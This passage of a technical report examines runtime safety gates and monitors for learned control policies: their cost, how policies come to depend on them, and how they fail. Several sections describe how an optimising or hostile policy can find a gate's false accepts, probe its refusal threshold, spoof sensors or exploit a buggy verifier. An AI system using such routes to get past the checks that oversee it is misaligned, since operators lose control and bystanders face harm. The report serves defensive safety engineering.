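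Engineers can often build safe states into a system. Programmers can group database changes into a transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all, and devices can keep the old version of their software until the new one has started correctly. Keeping the old software takes up storage, and a transaction may delay other work. Neither method can recall an email that someone has read. Engineers also need to protect these mechanisms from the policy, which could otherwise delete a backup.

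Physical safe states tend to require more spare resources or tighter limits on operation. Phan's rover has to turn back while it still has as much energy as it has used since the last power station, so it can use at most about half its battery on the way out. It can go further only if someone builds more stations. Grid operators pay for spare generating capacity, and in an emergency they cut off some customers to protect the rest. Cutting customers off counts as safe only if the specification accepts the harm to them. Airlines carry reserve fuel and keep twin-engine aircraft within a permitted flying time of a suitable airport, which makes some routes longer.

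Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest deploying an AI system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. This shortens the time each proof has to cover, but the system must be able to reach a safe mode whenever a period ends. An aircraft, for example, would need a runway within reach at that point.

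## How much progress and performance does a gate cost?

A gate that blocks every action of a parked car keeps the car safe, but the car never moves. The safety proofs described so far don't rule out such a gate, because they cover only what must never happen. A gate is useful only if it also leaves the policy enough freedom to do its job.

### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defines the two kinds of requirement involved. It treats a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states (if the system stops, its last state repeats forever) and a requirement as the set of runs that meet it.

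- A *safety property* is a requirement that a run can violate only at some identifiable point, after which no continuation could put things right.
- A *liveness property* is a requirement that a run can still meet after any finite beginning, whatever that beginning contains.

"The car never hits anything" is a safety property, because nothing that happens after a collision can undo it. "The car eventually arrives" is a liveness property, because a car that hasn't arrived yet still could, however long it has taken. Adding a two-hour deadline turns this into a safety property, because a car that hasn't arrived by then has failed for good.

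Alpern and Schneider prove that every requirement combines a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "Deliver the parcel without hitting anyone" splits into never hitting anyone and eventually delivering the parcel.

### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider concludes that a monitor that can only watch a program's steps and halt it can enforce only safety properties. The monitor can't see later steps, and the program might stop at any moment, so the monitor must reject a run at any point where stopping would break the requirement. To enforce "eventually deliver the parcel", it would have to reject every run at the first step, including those that would have ended in a delivery. In Schneider's example, a monitor can stop a seller who has been paid from doing anything except provide the service, but it can't make the seller provide it.

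A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. For example, it can't guarantee that nobody waits more than ten seconds for a resource, because halting the program doesn't stop the clock. Basin, Jugé and colleagues refine the theory in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of a second.

Gates can be more powerful than monitors that halt the system, because they replace actions instead. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), study monitors that can insert actions and hold back the program's own. They require a monitor to be *sound*, meaning its output always meets the requirement, and *transparent*, meaning it preserves runs that were already acceptable. A gate that refuses every action is sound but not transparent.

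Monitors that can delay a program's actions can provably enforce some liveness properties, such as the requirement that a program which does anything at all must eventually perform an audit. The monitor holds back all the program's actions until the audit and then releases them together. If the audit never comes, none of the actions take effect, which the requirement allows. The monitor therefore prevents unaudited actions but doesn't ensure that anything useful gets done.

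This method rarely works for physical systems. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email and then wait for the reply, and that some actions have a different effect if delayed. For example, a car's braking command is useless if the monitor releases it five seconds late.

A gate can guarantee progress if its fallback controller can finish the job, as BubbleSort can in Sha's sorting example. The same approach can enforce a deadline. Suppose a delivery vehicle must cover 60 km in two hours, and a verified fallback controller can always drive the route at 40 km/h. The fallback needs 90 minutes, so the gate can leave the policy in charge for the first 30 minutes even if the vehicle doesn't move. If it still hasn't moved by then, the fallback must take over. With a deadline, the recoverable set depends on the time left as well as the vehicle's position.

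The assumption about the fallback controller is hard to meet, because engineers would have to prove that the controller can get through traffic to the destination, which is much harder than proving that it can brake. In most of the systems described earlier, the fallback only keeps the system out of danger, and progress depends on the unverified policy.

### How a gate loses performance

A gate reduces performance most directly when its recoverable set is too cautious. A car that can detect obstacles 40 m ahead and brake at 6 m/s² can drive at √(2 × 6 × 40) ≈ 21.9 m/s (79 km/h) and stop in time, ignoring the delay between decisions. If the gate assumes the 1 m/s² braking available on icy roads, it limits the car to 8.9 m/s (32 km/h) on every road.

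Learned filters can also be too restrictive. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that removing one term from the training objective of a filter for a cart that balances a pole still produced a good filter but reduced control performance. The researchers attribute the reduction to the filter being more restrictive.

A gate can also leave a robot stuck. Suppose a pillar stands between a robot and its goal, and the policy proposes driving straight on. The closest safe action is to slow down and eventually stop. The robot then stays in front of the pillar, because the policy keeps proposing the same action and the gate keeps blocking it. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) calls such filters myopic, because they minimise the change to the current action without considering its effect on later rewards.

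In other cases the system oscillates. If the gate returns control as soon as the policy's action is acceptable, the policy may steer the system straight back to the boundary and trigger another intervention. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which policies that did not account for their filters caused this "chattering".

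A policy trained without the gate may also prepare for actions that the gate will block. A car preparing to overtake might move up close behind a lorry. If the gate then blocks the manoeuvre, the car is in a worse position than if it had planned to stay in its lane. A better safe policy may exist, but correcting one action at a time won't necessarily produce it.

### Returning control to the policy

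In some early versions of Simplex, the gate disabled the policy after its first unacceptable command, and a person had to re-enable it. Leaving the policy disabled can be dangerous. *Neural Simplex Architecture* describes an artificial pancreas whose fallback controller turns off the insulin pump. This prevents dangerously low blood sugar, which is the harm the gate guards against, but a patient with type 1 diabetes can't go without insulin for long.

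The 2019 paper proposes two rules for returning control to the policy. Under the first, the gate simulates the policy for a number of steps and returns control if it would not have to intervene during them. Under the second, the gate waits until the system is some distance inside the boundary at which the gate would take over. Neither rule affects safety, because the gate keeps checking the policy's actions afterwards.

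A simulated rover used the distance rule. When the rover was moving at its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the gate took over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 m of an obstacle. It returned control only when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 m away. Until then, the fallback controller stopped the rover, turned it to a randomly chosen safe heading and drove on. This gave the rover a way out of the kind of deadlock described above but did not guarantee that it would reach the target.

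In black-box Simplex, the policy regains control as soon as the gate accepts a new sequence. The system therefore runs smoothly only if the gate can check sequences quickly, as Mehmood, Bak and colleagues note in *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021).

*Neural Simplex Architecture* also describes how to retrain the policy after an intervention. While the fallback controller is in charge, the policy continues to propose actions, but they are not executed. Instead, the software simulates each proposed action for one step and assigns a reward, with a large penalty if the gate would have refused the action. It then uses these samples to update the policy. Training on the fallback controller's actions instead might make the policy just as cautious as the fallback.

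The researchers ran the rover 10,000 times from random starting positions, and the gate intervened in 456 runs. In those runs, the fallback controller was in charge for an average of 156 time steps. That is longer than the average run of the initial policy on its own, 139 steps, so interventions were rare but expensive. The researchers then tested successive versions of the policy without the gate, on the same 1,000 starting positions:

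| Outcome of 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 updates | After 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |
| Proposed an action the gate would refuse | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |

The number of runs that timed out rose before it fell, so some of the policy's dangerous behaviour seems at first to have given way to indecision. Even so, the 71,000 updates improved the policy more than three million additional steps of ordinary training did. Retraining concentrates on situations that the policy handles badly, which ordinary training may rarely reach. However, the obstacles were in the same places throughout, so the test is weak evidence of how the policy would perform elsewhere.

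For the artificial pancreas, the researchers deliberately started with a poorly trained policy. It eventually proposed an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs, and after retraining it did so in none. All the gate's interventions came in the first 400 of the 10,000 runs that used it. A better initial policy would have had less room to improve.

### Training with the gate from the start

Researchers can avoid much of this by training the policy with the same gate it will use later. Oh and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, this does not reduce performance in the long run. Their theorem concerns a *perfect* filter, which replaces every action that could take the system out of the largest possible safe set and changes no others.

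With a perfect filter, the system can execute any safe action but no unsafe ones, so the best policy behind the filter performs as well as the best safe policy. If a learning algorithm would find the best policy in an ordinary environment, it will also find the best policy in the filtered one.

This result compares the policy with the best *safe* policy. An unsafe policy might get more reward, for example by driving a car too fast to brake in time. The theorem also assumes that the environment's rules don't change, and it gives no upper bound on training time.

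A real gate's recoverable set is usually smaller than the largest safe set. The largest safe set contains every state from which some controller could keep the system safe, while the recoverable set contains only those from which the gate's own fallback controller can. With a smaller set, the same reasoning shows only that training can find the best policy that stays inside it. If that set excludes the only route to the goal, training cannot produce a policy that reaches the goal.

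Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car. In one task the car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or walls, and in the other it had to drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. One filter simulated the fallback controller until the car stopped, and the other used a neural network's estimate of safety. They trained each version five times.

The learner committed no violations while training with the simulating filter. With the neural filter it committed some, but fewer than an unfiltered learner whose runs ended after each violation. On both tasks, the policies trained with a filter finished with returns (total reward) at least as high as those trained without one. On the circle task, the policy trained with the simulating filter did significantly better. A filter only removes options, so it must have helped the learner find a better policy that was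 already available. Fast driving earns the most reward on that task but causes many crashes early in training, and the filter let the learner spend the time it would have lost to crashes on useful driving.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, report a similar benefit in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. In one experiment, an agent had to cross slippery tiles without falling into lava. The gate removed actions with a risk above a set limit, either 1% or 0.1%. With either limit, the agent earned high rewards early in training and had few accidents. Without the gate, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into lava.

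In a second experiment, the agent had to avoid an opponent while heading for a goal. The gated agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the ungated one never learned to avoid the opponent. The gate calculated in advance which moves could lead to capture, so the agent only had to learn the way to the goal. This advantage depended on an exact world model, which the software generated from the grid. The method works only for small sets of states.

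Zhang and colleagues ran a much harder test, in which a simulated humanoid with 29 joints has to keep every part of its body away from a person. One neural network learns how much harm each action would eventually lead to, another learns to correct dangerous actions, and the policy trains through these corrections. While walking, the robot had a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the return it earned without a filter. When a push was too hard for it to both stay upright and avoid the person, it fell away from the person.

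A 3% loss is small for such a complicated machine. But Zhang and colleagues say their safety estimates, which are learned, are not a formal certificate. A gate with a proof of safety might have to be more cautious and lose more performance.

### When is the cost small?

The evidence suggests that a gate reduces progress and performance only slightly when the policy can do its job well without approaching the edge of the recoverable set. For example, a robot crossing a mostly empty room loses little time by going around the pillars. It also helps if recovery is short and the policy has trained behind the gate. In such cases training may even be faster, because the gate keeps the learner from wasting time on accidents.

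A gate can make a system impractical when its task requires operating close to danger. In the black-box Simplex tests described earlier, no robots reached their targets in time when there were thirteen or more of them. A car whose gate makes it creep past every pedestrian has a similar problem. Training with the gate doesn't solve this, because the policy can't learn to take actions that the gate always blocks.

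Performance also falls sharply if the fallback controller aborts the task instead of pausing it. A delivery robot that stops for two seconds is barely delayed, but a drone that flies home after every intervention may never deliver anything. In most of the recent experiments, which are simulations, stopping or slowing down has little effect on performance, so the results don't apply to systems where an intervention ends the mission.

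### Does the policy come to depend on the gate?

Training behind a gate may not reward a policy for being safe on its own. Suppose the gate replaces any dangerous acceleration with full braking. Proposing to accelerate into a wall then has the same result, and earns the same reward, as proposing full braking. A policy can therefore be optimal behind the gate and still propose a crash whenever the gate is certain to intervene. The theorem of Oh and colleagues is consistent with this, because it guarantees good results only if the same gate remains in place after training.

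In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, researchers trained policies to balance an inverted pendulum. During training, a gate replaced every unrecoverable action with one from the fallback controller, and the policies learned from the replacement. When the researchers tested each policy without the gate from 1,000 starting positions, it proposed an unrecoverable action in every run, after about 15 steps on average out of a possible 500. Policies trained on random safe replacements also failed in every run. When the researchers instead penalised the policy for each unrecoverable proposal and ended the training run safely, the trained policy made no such proposals in any of the 1,000 tests.

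This shows that dependence can be severe, but the training method probably made it worse. The learner was trained on the replacement action, so it got no direct information about the action it had proposed. Zhang and colleagues instead update the policy using its own proposals and the results of the corrected actions, so it can learn to avoid proposals whose corrections reduce its reward. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a study of robots in a competitive game, reports the same effect, with a policy learning to "cooperate with the filter" by avoiding unnecessary interventions. The researchers also consider it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment.

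Learning to work with the gate in this way doesn't make the policy safe without it, because the policy learns to avoid only those interventions that reduce its reward. Penalizing every refused proposal addresses this, but not always completely. The rover's policy was trained with such a penalty from the start, yet before retraining, the gate would still have had to intervene in 10% of its test runs.

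The penalty also brings back a conflict that Zhang and colleagues designed their method to avoid. If it is too small, the policy may learn to incur it to gain more reward, and if it is too large, the policy may stay too far from the boundary. Developers who trust the gate can leave out the penalty and train the policy only on the task. Those who want the policy to be a second safeguard need to penalise refused proposals and test the policy in simulation with the gate switched off, since a safe record with the gate on doesn't show how the policy would behave without it.

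## Can an optimising policy find the gate's errors?

If every premise of the safety proof is true, no unsafe action passes the gate, so a hostile policy gains nothing by searching for a way past it. But if a premise is false, some unsafe actions may pass. Engineers can estimate how common these false accepts are by testing the gate on ordinary actions, but an optimising policy chooses the actions that score highest. If false accepts tend to score well, the policy will choose them far more often than they occurred in the tests.

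This can happen even if the policy isn't hostile. A car rewarded for arriving early benefits from any action that saves time. The gate blocks the fast actions it detects as dangerous, so an unusually large share of the fastest remaining actions may be dangerous in ways it doesn't detect.

### How search multiplies a small error rate

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the actions a policy could propose is a false accept. A policy that chooses at random hits one 0.1% of the time. Now suppose the policy searches 5,000 independent candidates and scores false accepts highest. It avoids them only if there are none among the 5,000, so the probability that it chooses one is

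1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 99.3%.

The gate and its error rate on ordinary actions are the same in both cases. To bring the probability back down to 0.1%, engineers would have to reduce the error rate to about 1 in 5 million. Searching 25 million candidates would then raise the probability to 99.3% again. Training is also a kind of search, since it can try millions of actions and reinforces the ones that earn reward.

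The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In every row below, 1 in 1,000 actions is a false accept.

| How the policy chooses | Where the false accepts are | Chance of choosing one |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Anywhere | 0.1% |
| Best of 5,000 | They score highest | 99.3% |
| Best of 5,000 | Half are spread evenly among the top-scoring 1% of actions | About 5% |
| Best of 5,000 | Their scores are no different from those of other actions | 0.1% |
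| Best of 5,000 | They are the only actions available in 1 in 1,000 situations, and never occur elsewhere | 0.1% |
| At random from the best 10% | They score highest | About 1% |

The most important assumption is that false accepts score well. A crash usually lowers the reward, so a policy that crashes in training should learn to avoid the actions that cause crashes. This protection fails if the harm falls on someone whose welfare isn't part of the reward, or happens after the run ends. It also fails if developers train the policy on the same faulty world model that the gate uses, because the crashes missing from that model never occur in training.

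The candidates must also differ enough from each other. Five thousand steering angles that differ by a thousandth of a degree are little more likely to include a false accept than one angle is. If the false accepts all occur in a few rare situations, testing more candidates in an ordinary situation doesn't help either. However, a policy that plans ahead can choose actions that lead to those rare situations, so the 0.1% in the fifth row holds only if the policy has no influence over which situations it meets.

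### Testing learned gates under pressure

A learned gate can have good average accuracy and still compare actions badly. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) studied robot-arm policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In simulation, learned critics estimated the risk of 16 candidate movements at each decision. Bolla measured the critics' accuracy by how often they rated a dangerous case as riskier than a safe one. Guessing would score 50%.

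The five critics that were given the proposed movement scored between 78% and 86% across all situations, but only 55% to 56% when comparing candidate movements within a single situation. A sixth critic, given the situation but not the movement, matched the best overall score. The critics had mostly learned which situations were dangerous. An optimising policy compares actions within one situation, so a good overall score is weak evidence that such a critic would work well against it.

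Bolla also ran the candidates through an exact copy of the simulator and then added errors to the object positions. With a median error of 2.35 mm, this check still scored 95% at detecting dangerous proposals. But when the policy's first proposal was unsafe and a safe alternative existed, the check picked a safe one only 61% of the time, compared with 100% without the errors and 28% by chance. The candidates came from the policy's normal random variation, so a policy searching for errors might do more damage. However, only 1,641 of the 46,202 decisions used to train the critics offered both safe and unsafe movements, and training on more such decisions might improve the critics.

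*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested gates both on sampled states and in simulated flight. One aircraft flies straight unless the gate takes over, while another, the pursuer, tries to hit it. Each gate is a neural network that estimates the states from which the pursuer could force a collision. DeepReach and MADR are earlier methods of training such a network, and ConDR is the paper's new method. Every flight in the table began in a state that an exact calculation had shown to be safe.

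| Gate | Share of unsafe states classified as safe | Collisions with a simple pursuer | Collisions with a learned pursuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.8% | 21.5% |
| MADR | 2.7% | 9.0% | 17.2% |
| DeepReach | 0.22% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| ConDR | 0.09% | 0% | 0.4% |

The simple pursuer always turns towards the other aircraft, and the learned one uses a neural network's estimate of the most dangerous manoeuvre. Against the learned pursuer, MADR prevented only a fifth of the collisions, although it had classified more than 97% of unsafe states correctly.

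The first column counts states and the others count flights, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. A flight passes through many states, and the pursuer keeps pushing the aircraft towards the boundary of the safe region, where misclassification is most likely. Some collisions may also have happened because the network chose the wrong escape manoeuvre. DeepReach did no worse against the learned pursuer, though its results varied widely between training runs. The experiment shows how an opposing aircraft can expose a gate's errors, but it doesn't test a gated policy that searches for them.

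Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, attacked seven safety filters for humanoid robots. Their attacker is an ordinary user who asks the robot to reach an extra point before its original goal. The robot can safely reach either point from its starting position. But it may arrive at the extra point with its arm in a position, or moving at a speed, that leaves the filter unable to prevent a collision on the way to the original goal.

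The researchers selected scenarios in which such an attack was possible, then gave each search method 125 trials per scenario. Random search caused failures in 35.2% of trials. A guided search, which concentrated on the points that had scored best so far, caused failures in 65.5%. Collisions and robots getting stuck both counted as failures, so some attacks may have prevented progress without causing harm. The researchers also reproduced one attack against each filter on a real robot.

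Adjusting the filter didn't reliably solve the problem. In one case, Bao and colleagues made the filter move the arm away from the obstacle faster, which stopped the attack at first. At higher settings the attack worked again because the arm couldn't move as fast as the filter required. The filters they tested correct only the current command and don't check whether recovery will remain possible. They therefore lack the recoverable set that the induction proof depends on, so the attacks aren't evidence against gates that have one. A policy that chooses its own intermediate goals could exploit the same weakness without a malicious user.

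### Errors that ordinary optimisation finds

Even without an attacker, a policy can reach situations that a learned gate wasn't trained on. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) points out that these gates are usually trained on experience collected from a cautious safety policy. Their risk estimates are then good for cautious actions but unreliable for the actions of a policy trying to complete a task, because those actions are rare in the training data.

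*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) describes a failure of this kind in a simulated cart that balances a pole. The goal-seeking policy moved the cart towards states that the safety policy had rarely visited in training. The system switched to the safety policy before the mistake, but the cart still failed.

A learned world model can make such states look safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a car that must avoid two regions, one of which is missing from the model's training data. The model predicts that a car entering that region will jump to a safe place. A gate that relies on this prediction would let the car drive in.

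Their solution is to train several networks to predict the next state and treat a transition as unsafe if the networks disagree too much. They set the threshold so that the gate classifies most familiar transitions as familiar. That limits false alarms, but not how often the networks agree on a wrong prediction in an unfamiliar situation, and an optimiser could still find those cases.

The humanoid tests of Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, are evidence that a learned filter can cope with a policy trained purely for reward. The filter kept learning alongside the policy from a store of past experience, including unsafe and nearly unsafe moments, so it could learn from the results when the policy's behaviour changed. A filter that stops learning at deployment loses this advantage if the policy keeps changing.

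*Turning Safety into Competence* trained the filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail. This can expose errors before the task policy finds them, but only if the opponent is good at finding them. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about testing in general, since an adversary may be better at finding dangerous inputs than the people who tested the system.

### Can engineers remove the errors?

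If the safety margin is larger than the gate's worst error, the gate makes no false accepts, however long the policy searches. A margin based on the average error can still allow them, because the policy can find the larger errors. This is why Givens and colleagues train their network to satisfy a stricter safety condition than necessary. They prove that if the network meets this condition everywhere, its safe region remains valid as long as model errors don't exceed the margin.

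To test this, they made the pursuer faster and the other aircraft slower than the gate assumed. Collision rates stayed about the same until the percentage change in speed roughly equalled the margin, for example 5% for a margin of 0.05. Larger margins made the gate more restrictive. Adding a margin to the older gates after training could also prevent every collision in the simpler version of the problem, but those gates then intervened 60% to 80% more often than ConDR.

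The proof requires the network to meet the condition everywhere, but Givens and colleagues could check this only by sampling. They used 200,000 samples to calculate an error bound that holds, with 99.9% confidence, for 99% of the sampled distribution. The bound is useful for predicting ordinary behaviour, but a policy that searches for errors would search the other 1%, where the bound may not hold.

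A mathematical proof can cover that remainder. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives an exact condition for a common type of neural network to be a valid barrier certificate, and an algorithm that can prove or disprove its validity. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) builds the check into training, so that the network is provably valid once its training error reaches zero. These proofs remove false accepts on the world model, so a policy can benefit only from errors in the model, the state estimate or the implementation.

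Updating the gate with data that the policy helped to collect can also introduce errors. A new region may appear safe only because of chance patterns in the data used to construct it. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) therefore proposes a new region from one set of data and certifies it on another, and the gate adopts the region only if the certification succeeds.

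### Limiting search and feedback

If some false accepts remain, developers could make them harder to find by having the policy choose at random from the best 10% of its candidates instead of always taking the best. In the earlier example, this reduces the chance of a false accept from 99.3% to about 1%, but performance falls somewhat. The method works only if the policy follows the rule or a trusted program makes the choice. Even then, a hostile policy could submit a list of only false accepts.

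Refusals also help a policy learn where the gate's boundary is. Suppose a policy has narrowed the clear road that the gate requires at a certain speed to between 30 and 40 m. It can halve this range with each proposal and find the threshold to within 1 cm in ten proposals. If the threshold is slightly too low, the policy can then drive at a distance that the gate accepts but that is too short. Operators could leave the fallback controller in charge after several refusals, but that would also penalise harmless mistakes.

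Restricting feedback is less useful if the policy or an attacker can practise elsewhere. Bao and colleagues assume that their attacker knows the filter's settings and can search in an offline simulation before sending any request to the real robot. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) reports that attackers without access to a controller's internals could use examples of safe behaviour to alter its observations and cause safety violations. These learned controllers had no separate gate, but the result suggests that secrecy alone is weak protection.

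### Other ways to affect the outcome

A gate that checks every steering command can still fail if the policy can change the sensor readings. *Data-Driven and Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (2024) describes an attack that injects false sensor readings to make the system appear well inside its safe region. The filter then passes unsafe actions even though it applies its rule correctly. Engineers therefore have to keep the policy from writing to the sensors, the gate's memory or the fallback controller, and check every other output that could cause harm.

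Access controls can't remove all of the policy's influence on the sensors, because its ordinary actions also affect what they detect. Suppose a camera overestimates distances in low sun. A policy rewarded for speed might learn to prefer roads that face the sun, since the gate lets it drive faster there. The gate can prevent this by checking each action against every state consistent with the readings, if the designers have allowed for a large enough error. *GUARDIAN* (2026) takes this approach by including uncertainty about the state in a safety filter meant to withstand attacks on perception.

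### Does offline verification face the same pressure?

Training a policy until it passes an offline verifier can also select for the verifier's errors. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses such a loop to train a safety function for a gate. The verifier looks for a state where the function fails, adds it to the training data and checks the retrained function. This repeats until the verifier finds no more failures or runs out of time. Developers could train a policy in the same way. Repeated checking does no harm if the verifier is sound, but if the verifier has a bug, the loop may end with an unsafe policy that passes because it happens to trigger the bug.

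Suppose each training attempt has a 1% chance of producing a safe policy and a 0.1% chance of producing an unsafe one that the verifier wrongly passes. If the attempts are independent and the developers stop at the first pass, the policy they deploy has a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) of being unsafe. If the task is so difficult that only 1 attempt in 10,000 produces a safe policy, and the verifier's error rate stays the same, the chance rises to 10 in 11 (about 91%).

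Developers can reduce this risk by freezing the policy and checking it with a second verifier that played no part in training. The frozen policy may still contain an error that both verifiers missed, but it can't adapt further. A policy behind a gate may continue to learn after deployment, which gives it more opportunities to find false accepts. Training the policy with the gate it will later run behind helps performance, but it also gives the policy a chance to learn that gate's errors.

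Developers can freeze a gated policy and test its actions in simulation with a slower, more accurate check. Any action that the gate passes and the slower check rejects may be a false accept. Unlike a proof about the gate, the measured rate of false accepts applies only to the policy tested. Developers have to repeat the tests whenever they retrain the policy, because the new version may choose different actions.

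## What does the guarantee mean when its assumptions are monitored at run time?

Every guarantee described so far is conditional. Let A stand for all the assumptions behind a safety proof, such as a sound world model, accurate sensors and working brakes. If A holds, the probability of harm is at most p, but if A fails, the guarantee sets no limit on that probability. The value of p is zero for a gate that keeps the system in the recoverable set, and designers choose it for a gate that limits risk.

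An *assumption monitor* is a run-time test of whether A still holds. The gate checks whether an action is safe according to the world model, while the monitor checks whether the world still behaves like the model. If the monitor's test fails, the system switches to a response that should be safe without A. Monitoring can make the system much safer, but it has three limitations.

First, some assumptions cannot be observed. The braking car's gate assumes that the car can brake at 6 m/s². Under gentle braking, the car moves the same way on a dry road as on a wet one where it can manage only 4 m/s². The difference shows in its motion only when it brakes hard, and by then it may be too close to stop. Sensors also cannot confirm that other drivers will not pull out in the next few seconds.

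Detection also takes time. Suppose the road turns wet and the monitor needs two seconds to detect this. At 20 m/s the car covers 40 m in that time and then needs another 50 m to stop. The alarm therefore prevents a crash only if the obstacle was at least 90 m away when the road became wet.

Finally, the response has to be safe even when A doesn't hold. To be sure of stopping wherever the road turns wet, the car would always have to keep the distance a wet road requires, and then it wouldn't need a monitor for wet roads. The monitor is useful when conditions change well before the change becomes dangerous, for example when rain begins on an empty road.

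### A bound for the whole system

Suppose A fails in a fraction q of runs. When it fails, the monitor misses the failure, or detects it too late, in a fraction m of cases. When the monitor does detect it in time, the fallback controller still fails to prevent harm in a fraction f. Adding the three ways in which harm can occur gives

P(harm) ≤ (1 − q)p + qm + q(1 − m)f.

The first term covers runs in which A holds, the second covers failures of A that the monitor misses, and the third covers those it detects but the fallback controller can't handle. The bound is pessimistic because it counts every missed failure as harm.

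With p = 10⁻⁴, q = 1%, m = 5% and f = 2%, the three terms are 0.99 × 10⁻⁴, 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, which add up to about 7.9 × 10⁻⁴. The next table expresses this total in harmful runs per 10,000 and shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Case | While A holds | Missed failures of A | Fallback failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.99 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 7.9 |
| No monitor | 0.99 | 100 | – | 101 |
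| No harm at all while A holds | 0 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 6.9 |
| Half as many missed failures | 0.99 | 2.5 | 1.95 | 5.4 |
| Half as many fallback failures | 0.99 | 5.0 | 0.95 | 6.9 |
| A fails half as often | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.95 | 4.4 |

The monitor reduces the bound by a factor of about 13. Most of the remaining risk comes from the monitor and the fallback controller, so even a perfect guarantee under the assumptions A would reduce the total by only an eighth. Making A fail less often reduces the risk most, which is one reason to build margins for model error into the design.

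These figures are hard to measure. The 5% and 2% must be failure rates in the conditions where A has failed, and those rates may be much higher than average, as with the controllers in fog. An assumption that nobody thought of has no monitor, so the system misses every failure of it, and q must include those failures too.

The calculation should also include harm from false alarms. Suppose the monitor raises a false alarm in 1% of the runs where A holds, and the emergency response, perhaps stopping on a motorway, causes harm in 2% of those cases. Unless p already includes this harm, it adds about 2 harmful runs per 10,000, twice as many as the original guarantee allows.

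### Checking observations against the verified model

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, generate monitors from the same model that engineers used for the safety proof. Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. In their simulation, the maximum level is 1 and the controller sets the flow every two seconds. If the level is x, the controller may choose any flow between −1 and (1 − x)/2, so that the tank is at most exactly full by the next decision. ModelPlex produces three monitors:

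- The *controller monitor* checks that the chosen flow is within these limits before the command takes effect. This is a gate.
- The *model monitor* compares successive measurements. The new level must equal the old level plus the flow multiplied by the elapsed time, and no more than two seconds may have passed.
- The *prediction monitor* checks whether the tank would stay safe until the next decision even if the real flow differed from the command by a set amount.

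The model monitor can detect a faulty valve while the tank is still half empty. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system starts in a permitted state and passes every model check, its current state is safe. This theorem covers only what has already happened, so the valve could still fail a moment later. For the prediction monitor, they prove that the system stays safe until the next decision if the real flow stays within the allowed error. They say no guarantee is possible without some limit on the error. The monitors therefore replace the assumption that the model is exact with the weaker assumption that its error is bounded.

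The simulation shows why detection alone isn't enough. At 4 seconds the controller chose an unsafe flow, and the controller monitor replaced the command before it took effect. At 12 seconds the real inflow rose above the commanded flow by 0.05 per second. The model monitor detected this at 14 seconds, after an extra 0.1 of water had entered, and the system drained the tank in time. If the controller had been filling the tank at the maximum permitted rate, the tank would have overflowed before the alarm. A prediction monitor that allowed for this error would have kept 0.1 of the tank free.

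In their 2018 follow-up, *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer explain why these two interventions have different guarantees. They prove that a fallback controller can always correct a bad command, because it can replace the command before it has any physical effect. A departure from the model, however, has already had physical effects by the time anyone can measure it. Their recovery theorem for this case requires the fallback controller to act at the start of the departure. The theorem also uses the original equations to describe what happens next, so it doesn't show that the fallback controller works if the system continues to violate them.

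With exact measurements, the model monitor would catch every departure visible in the variables it compares, at the moments when it compares them. Real sensors have errors, so the monitor must trade false alarms against missed faults. Suppose each level reading can be wrong by up to 0.05 in either direction. The change between two readings can then differ from the predicted change by 0.1 when nothing is wrong. A monitor that avoids every false alarm must tolerate that difference, so in any one cycle it would miss the extra inflow about half the time. Comparing readings three cycles apart would always reveal the fault, because the extra water would amount to 0.3, but detection would take six seconds.

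The 2018 paper deals with such errors by building them into the model and the monitor. It also notes a harder problem, which is that the variables determining whether a model is accurate often can't be measured, so the monitor must infer them from how other variables change.

The 2016 evaluation measures how easily engineers can produce the monitors and reports no rates of false alarms or missed failures. A prototype automatically generated controller monitors for the tank, a cruise control, a speed-limit system and a ground robot, taking between 0.3 and 23.4 seconds for each. It generated a full model monitor only for the tank because it couldn't yet handle the equations of more complicated systems.

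The run-time monitoring in Ammann's programme thesis for Safeguarded AI is the same kind of check, but it alerts people to anomalies. If a person then has to choose the response, their reaction time adds to the detection delay.

### Statistical tests

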